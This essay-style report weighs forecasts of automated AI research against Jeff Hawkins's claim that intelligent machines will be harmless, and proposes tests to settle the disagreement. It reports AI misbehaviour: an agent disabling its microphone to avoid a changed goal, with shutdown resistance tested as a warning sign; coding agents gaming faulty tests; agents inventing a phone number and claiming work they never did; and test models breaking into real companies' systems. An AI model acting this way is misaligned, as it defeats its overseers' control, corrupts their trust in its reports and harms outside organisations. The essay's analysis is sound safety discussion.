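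The calculation starts from METR's figures. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to about 1.9, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7. Because computing power also limits progress, research labour would have to be about 2.6 times as fast to produce that gain, according to Greenblatt's formula. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

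| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to versions that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. An error in that data would move several dates at once. The group's earlier model is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why the model was wrong.

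The evidence would be much less surprising if METR's lower figure were correct. At an overall pace of 1.4, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The drastic change in the forecasts therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic's own models or the whole industry's are the better measure of progress, which METR did not settle.

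The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind, mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), expects a longer wait. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, an outcome that Hawkins's argument was meant to rule out.

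Mathematics is only a partial guide to AI research, because a proof does not require experiments. AI researchers have to wait for models to train, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

### From the laboratory to everything else

If AI research did speed up dramatically, the gains would reach different fields at different speeds. A better training method could improve robot models as well as language models, and a faster program could run more simulated practice on the same computers. But a better robot model cannot make up for a shortage of robots, and factories take time to build. An automated AI company could therefore surpass people at most digital work well before machines could replace nurses or plumbers.

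In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and institutions change than by what the models can do. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, connect its records and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

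The argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects is persuasive for hospitals and schools, and for most of the benefits people hope for. It is weaker for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the day training ends. Slow adoption elsewhere would then do little to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI, except by reducing the revenue that pays for computers.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) treats research progress and its wider effects as separate questions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about a threefold speed-up in AI progress and about signs that it had transformed society. The sign of extremely rapid growth was an unprecedented rise in the world's energy consumption, while the signs of instability were an unprecedented fall in consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19.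 A company could triple the pace of its research without causing any of these, at least for a while.

### A map with no destination

Hawkins thinks that even a very fast intelligence explosion would produce harmless machines, unless people made them dangerous. In *A Thousand Brains*, he compares the neocortex to a map and writes that "a map has no motivations on its own". An engineer who builds an artificial neocortex can leave out the drives that the old brain supplies.

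Hawkins then considers a machine that pursues a harmful goal and will not stop. He thinks this requires two unlikely things. The machine would have to accept its first instruction but ignore every later one, and nobody would have a reason to design it that way. It would also have to control enough of the world's communications, production and transport to prevent people from stopping it. It could instead use blackmail, for example by threatening to use nuclear weapons, but Hawkins notes that people already guard against this by requiring more than one person to launch a missile.

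Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features, like the one in his car, which normally obeys the pedals but brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle. *Nothing to worry about in AGI* describes an interview with Sam Harris in which Hawkins accepted that people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but said that they don't. The article finds this unconvincing, because a norm protects people only as long as everyone keeps to it.

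### Why a useful machine needs goals

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a world model and a goal are separate. But he points out that people will want machines with goals, and that Hawkins wants them too. Hawkins says, for example, that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and then find them lying in the sun.

So engineers have to add something that motivates the robot to build. In Byrnes's sketch, this is a simple counterpart to the brain's steering subsystem, and it judges the plans that the learning part proposes. The judging part cannot understand the world, because it would then need motives of its own, and engineers would face the same problem again. It has to learn which of the learning part's thoughts to reward.

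Suppose the robot is building an oxygen machine for the Mars base and a gear needs a lubricant, but there is none. The judging part has no information about lubricants. It starts with a signal that the finished base is good. When the robot works out that the base needs an oxygen machine, the judging part marks thoughts about that machine as good too, and then does the same for the gear and the lubricant. This lets the robot solve problems its designers never considered, but it can go wrong in two ways.

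- **The designers may specify the wrong goal.** Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and gets approval when the share price rises. It makes good decisions for a year or two, then discovers that hacking the stock exchange would raise the price much further.
- **The machine's learned values may drift away from the specified goal.** Byrnes's example is Hawkins, who writes approvingly about how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. If people can learn to resist the drives that evolution gave them, a machine might learn to resist the ones its designers gave it.

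A mild form of the problem with specified goals is already common. The coding agents that found a way to pass a faulty test pursued roughly what their developers had rewarded, which was passing tests, instead of doing honest work.

Byrnes also answers Hawkins's point that nobody would design a machine to ignore later instructions. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and its owner walks over to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that hearing the new instruction would change its goal, and the coffee would never arrive. It judges this outcome by its present goal, so it switches off its microphone, even though nobody designed it to disobey. Many goals would lead a capable planner to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged, because all of these help it succeed.

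Byrnes supports giving the machine a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless the owner changes their mind, or always doing what the owner wants, but says that nobody knows how to specify such a complicated goal precisely. He is open to a proposal to train a neural network to judge the machine's plans, but does not know which examples would reliably teach it to prefer plans that leave people in control. He also wants safety features, but doubts that they can work like automatic brakes. A simple program might block a robot from copying itself, but a robot that is much cleverer than the program and wants to make copies will look for a way round it, so the block will last only if the robot also wants to keep it.

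Hawkins is more convincing about a pure world model, since a program that only predicts what would happen has no goal that would lead it to resist anyone. But companies are selling agents, which have to pursue goals to be worth buying. Byrnes shows that dangerous behaviour can arise without anyone designing it, though he acknowledges that he hasn't proved these agents will become dangerous. Hawkins therefore needs evidence that engineers can prevent such behaviour.

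### Break-ins during tests

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about harm from present systems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been asked to attack simulated targets, but a configuration mistake gave them access to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. METR investigated how agents behaved in a separate hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

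In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly even though people had made the original mistake. The models had found signs that their surroundings were real, but gave these signs too little weight and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Hawkins could fairly say that these models showed no desire for power, since people had told them to break into computers and had accidentally given them access to real ones. But the incidents are a problem for his argument because the models did harm without that desire. They had an ordinary assigned goal, considerable skill in one field and a mistaken model of their own situation. They did not need to fly aeroplanes, understand every culture or control the world's transport. Hawkins also relies on people not to give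 machines dangerous access, and in these cases people gave it without noticing.

The incidents do not show that a machine could seize lasting control. The companies regained control of their models, and entering a few organisations' systems is very different from defeating all human efforts to stop an attack. To do that, a machine would have to keep running while skilled people, with AI tools of their own, searched for it and shut down the computers it used. It might also need physical help from people or robots.

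A machine could cause serious damage without achieving that, and it would not need a motive of its own if a person supplied one. Forethought's list of dangers from rapid progress includes new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and a seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable AI. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Hawkins accepts that people could misuse AI, so his confidence about machine motives does little to rule out these dangers.

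Faster research can also help defenders. Agents that find security flaws can help repair them, and the automated researchers at Anthropic were working to make models more honest. The outcome depends partly on whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research. It probably can for well-measured failures, but it may not for failures that nobody has noticed yet, because that work depends on the kind of judgement that models still lack.

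People would also have less time to react. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At the twofold pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, the crisis would last six and a half days. A company that now has six months to find and fix a dangerous fault before its models improve by a given amount would have three months.

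## Observations that would decide the question

Predictions of when AI will surpass human experts differ by more than a decade, so it helps to know whose past predictions came true.

### How recent forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions against events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI's progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much, and reading their "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have given good predictions.

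The table lists some of the largest forecasting errors. The programming forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on very hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% at the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
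| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. The programming test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The errors in the table also have a common cause, which makes them closer to one big mistake than to five separate ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many forecasts assumed it would partly fade.

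Most of the questions concern digital work that a computer can check. Forecasters who expected little effect on economic output and employment by now were right, and some predictions about jobs have overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. The correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four all overestimated AI, for example by predicting that it would make radiologists obsolete or that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be exaggerated, so one success in five is not a fair score for forecasters in general.

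There is even less evidence about robots. According to Robots in Life, Brooks has graded his own predictions every year since 2018, and in January 2026 he called companies' claims about the imminent mass deployment of humanoids "just not plausible". The past 18 months are a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than most forecasters do, but a weak reason to expect the same in plumbing or running a school.

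### What opposing camps have agreed on

An observation can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expected different things. If an event happens that one side gave a 60% chance and the other gave 5%, the odds that the first side is right rise twelvefold. If both sides had given it 90%, the odds would not change.

Two well-known camps have found surprisingly little that could test their disagreement in the next few years. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate AI research and then improve very rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change, as with electricity. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps thought that AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, where models reached 100% in 2026. But neither would be very surprised if AI still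 could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *AI 2027* about "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* gives no equally clear condition for abandoning its view.

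Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029, but they did not define the phrase. If mathematics counts as science, an OpenAI model arguably proved them wrong in May 2026 by disproving the unit distance conjecture. The camps have promised to develop shared measures that would show earlier which of them is right.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a more formal method, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried in 2023. The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe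 by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The best indicator they found for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude that an AI system could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even this indicator is open to interpretation, since a system that rents servers from several companies and restarts its own copies might qualify, or the test might require one that can break into secured computers and hide there.

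The institute asks its expert panel about a wider range of indicators. The table gives the median year for three of them, from surveys in late 2025 and spring 2026. The first and third rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Indicator | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 80% of software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
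| Three companies with five or fewer full-time employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 |
| Most panel members agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050 | 2047 |

The last row assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It therefore leaves out physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing. The question is also about what panel members will believe, which may differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a reader objected to how it had presented a question of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

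### Five tests

None of these indicators tests Hawkins's premises separately. The tests in the next table would come closer, though neither side has agreed to the thresholds. His two premises about change share a test, and the last row tests the critics' premise that gains in AI research compound.

| Premise | Test | Result Hawkins would expect | Result that would favour his critics |
|---|---|---|---|
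| Machines must learn what they know | Robots learn a trade in unfamiliar workshops | Apprentices qualify first | Half the robots qualify at least as soon as half the apprentices |
| The world and its tasks keep changing | A machine works through 12 rule changes without retraining | It loses its lead | It beats people in the first week after at least 10 changes |
| Human abilities are too varied | Agents compete with organisations on ten long projects | Organisations win most of them | Agents win at least nine |
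| Learning needs physical interaction | AI directs experiments on fixed equipment | The gain stays within the limit for faster thinking | The gain is at least twice that limit |
| AI research compounds | AI does AI research with fixed computing power | Progress stays steady or slows | Four doublings of efficiency in a row, each quicker than the last |

### Learning a trade

Twenty robots and twenty apprentices could learn to repair bicycles, each in a different workshop under an ordinary mechanic, and take the same practical exam every month. The robots could arrive with any amount of general training, since the apprentices would arrive with many years' experience handling objects. But nobody could steer the robots remotely, and engineers could not collect data in the workshops beforehand.

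Companies have run small parts of this test. Figure tried its robots in unfamiliar homes, and NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learned short tasks from five demonstrations. Live Science's *Have your say* reports that Tau Robotics has begun hiring out robots to clean homes in San Francisco, but that doesn't show how fast the robots learn. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots still failed at about 88% of household tasks. No published trial has compared robots with apprentices over a whole trade.

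The researchers would also need to move each trained robot's software to a second workshop. Suppose the first robot takes twice as long to train as an apprentice, but its copies adjust to a new workshop in only two weeks. Hawkins would win the original test, but the robots could still overtake human mechanics within a few years.

### Working through rule changes

A customs office would suit the second test. For a year, a machine and a team of clerks would classify the same imported goods, and the machine would have to be ahead at the start. The rules would change 12 times, on dates that neither side knew. Both sides would receive six of the changes in writing. The other six would be changes in how inspectors apply the rules, which both sides could discover only when inspectors rejected their work. The machine could keep notes, but its developers could not retrain it.

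If the two sides were equally good, the machine would win at least 10 of the 12 comparisons only about 2% of the time. If the machine won only after the written changes, that would support the view that agents can store explicit rules but have trouble acquiring practical judgement.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that combines human competitors, repeated rule changes and a ban on retraining. Tablan and colleagues tested a memory for a simulated bank, but the bank's policies did not change. *Continual Learning Exam* had no human competitors. Wilson reports that Metaculus compares bots with people in a changing world, but developers can replace the models between seasons.

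### Agents against an organisation

The third test needs a project with no predetermined correct answer, such as reducing flooding in a town and persuading residents to accept the plan. Three teams would each get $5 million and six months. The first would consist only of AI agents, which could hire people for physical errands. The other two would be human organisations, one without AI and one with it. Independent judges would compare the results without knowing which team produced them.

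If the agents beat the organisation that works without AI, that would count against the collective claim. If they also matched the third team, people would be adding nothing that the judges could detect. Ten such projects would cost $150 million, which helps explain why nobody has tried this.

Smaller trials in real settings are becoming common. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, but development cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the money checking whether Apple had finished its review. The researchers also found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. A pass-or-fail score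 would have hidden both the spending on checks and the invented number.

Company demonstrations are harder to interpret. Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or the logs. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much people had contributed or whether the agents had copied existing software. No human team competed on the same project for either the app or the operating system.

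Tiny companies worth $10 billion, which the panel asked about, would be easier to observe but weaker evidence, because a company with five employees can buy services from thousands of people who work elsewhere.

### Experiments on fixed equipment

For experimental science, the limit on how much faster thinking alone can speed up the work provides a threshold. Suppose records from similar laboratories put the share of time spent thinking, *p*, at 30%. Even if thinking took no time, the work would be only 1.43 times as fast. If an AI-directed laboratory with the same equipment and staff reached results three times as fast, it must have used fewer, shorter or better-arranged experiments. Requiring twice the limit leaves room for errors in measuring *p*.

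The researchers should count only findings that another laboratory has reproduced, because agents can write papers much faster than they can produce knowledge. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gave nine agents research directions from scientists at US national laboratories, along with the papers to follow up. None of the 135 papers the agents wrote met all the scientists' conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because a paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave figures that contradicted its records.

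OpenAI and Ginkgo ran part of this test with their protein experiments, but no competing team of human scientists had the same robots and the same six months.

### AI research on fixed computing power

A company could test whether gains in training efficiency compound by giving automated researchers a fixed set of computers for several years. Efficiency has recently doubled roughly every 7.6 months, and if gains compound, each doubling should take less time than the last. If doubling times varied at random, four in a row would get steadily shorter only one time in 24.

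The fixed budget would have to cover the agents as well as their experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that leading researchers have spent as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

Short trials have given mixed results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes a Berkeley test in which researchers deleted the main contribution from the code of published papers. Given five hours per case, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a replacement that beat the original in 28 of 48.

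Both trials scored the agents on measurable results, so measurability cannot explain the difference. The Berkeley agents knew which part of a program was missing, and the models may have been trained on some of the papers, whereas Epoch's agents had to find a new idea.

OpenRSI, an early-stage project, is building larger tests that compare agents with the human method they start from. One sample task uses 18,432 chip-hours per run, or more than two years on a single high-end chip. Even tests this large would not show whether progress keeps getting faster, and AI companies have little reason to stop buying computers for long enough to find out.

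### Results that would settle little

A record score on a static benchmark would do little to settle the question, because both sides already expect one. A staged video of a robot fixing a sink would also do little if it came without a success rate.

A cheap robot would be similarly weak evidence. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030, but a robot could meet that description by learning tasks as simple as stacking cups.

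Sceptics can also read too much into one failure of one model. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent may fail because a website blocks automated visitors, which reveals nothing about the skill being tested. Real weaknesses can also disappear quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Hawkins would have much better evidence if several companies' best models kept failing at the same kind of work for years, despite good tools and serious efforts to fix the problem.

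### Superiority in every field

Hawkins's strongest claim, that no machine can surpass people in every field, is nearly impossible to test. Suppose there are 10,000 fields, and a machine beats the best people in 300 chosen at random. If people were ahead in 1% of all fields, the machine would have had only a 5% chance of winning all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰). Researchers could therefore be fairly confident that people lead in fewer than 100 fields, but they could not conclude that people lead in none.

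Testing all 10,000 fields would not solve the problem. If each test had a 1% chance of wrongly showing a human lead, people would appear to lead in about 100 fields even if they led in none. New fields would also appear before the testing ended. Hawkins's claim could be consistent with almost any result, so an employer or a government would learn very little from a failure to refute it.

Researchers can sample fields to test weaker claims, such as that people still lead in at least a tenth of fields or that organisations still beat agents on long projects. Safety claims pose a different problem, because the clearest proof that AI can gain a dangerous advantage would be a system that had already gained one. Governments would therefore need to act on earlier warning signs, such as a system that can resist shutdown in a controlled test.
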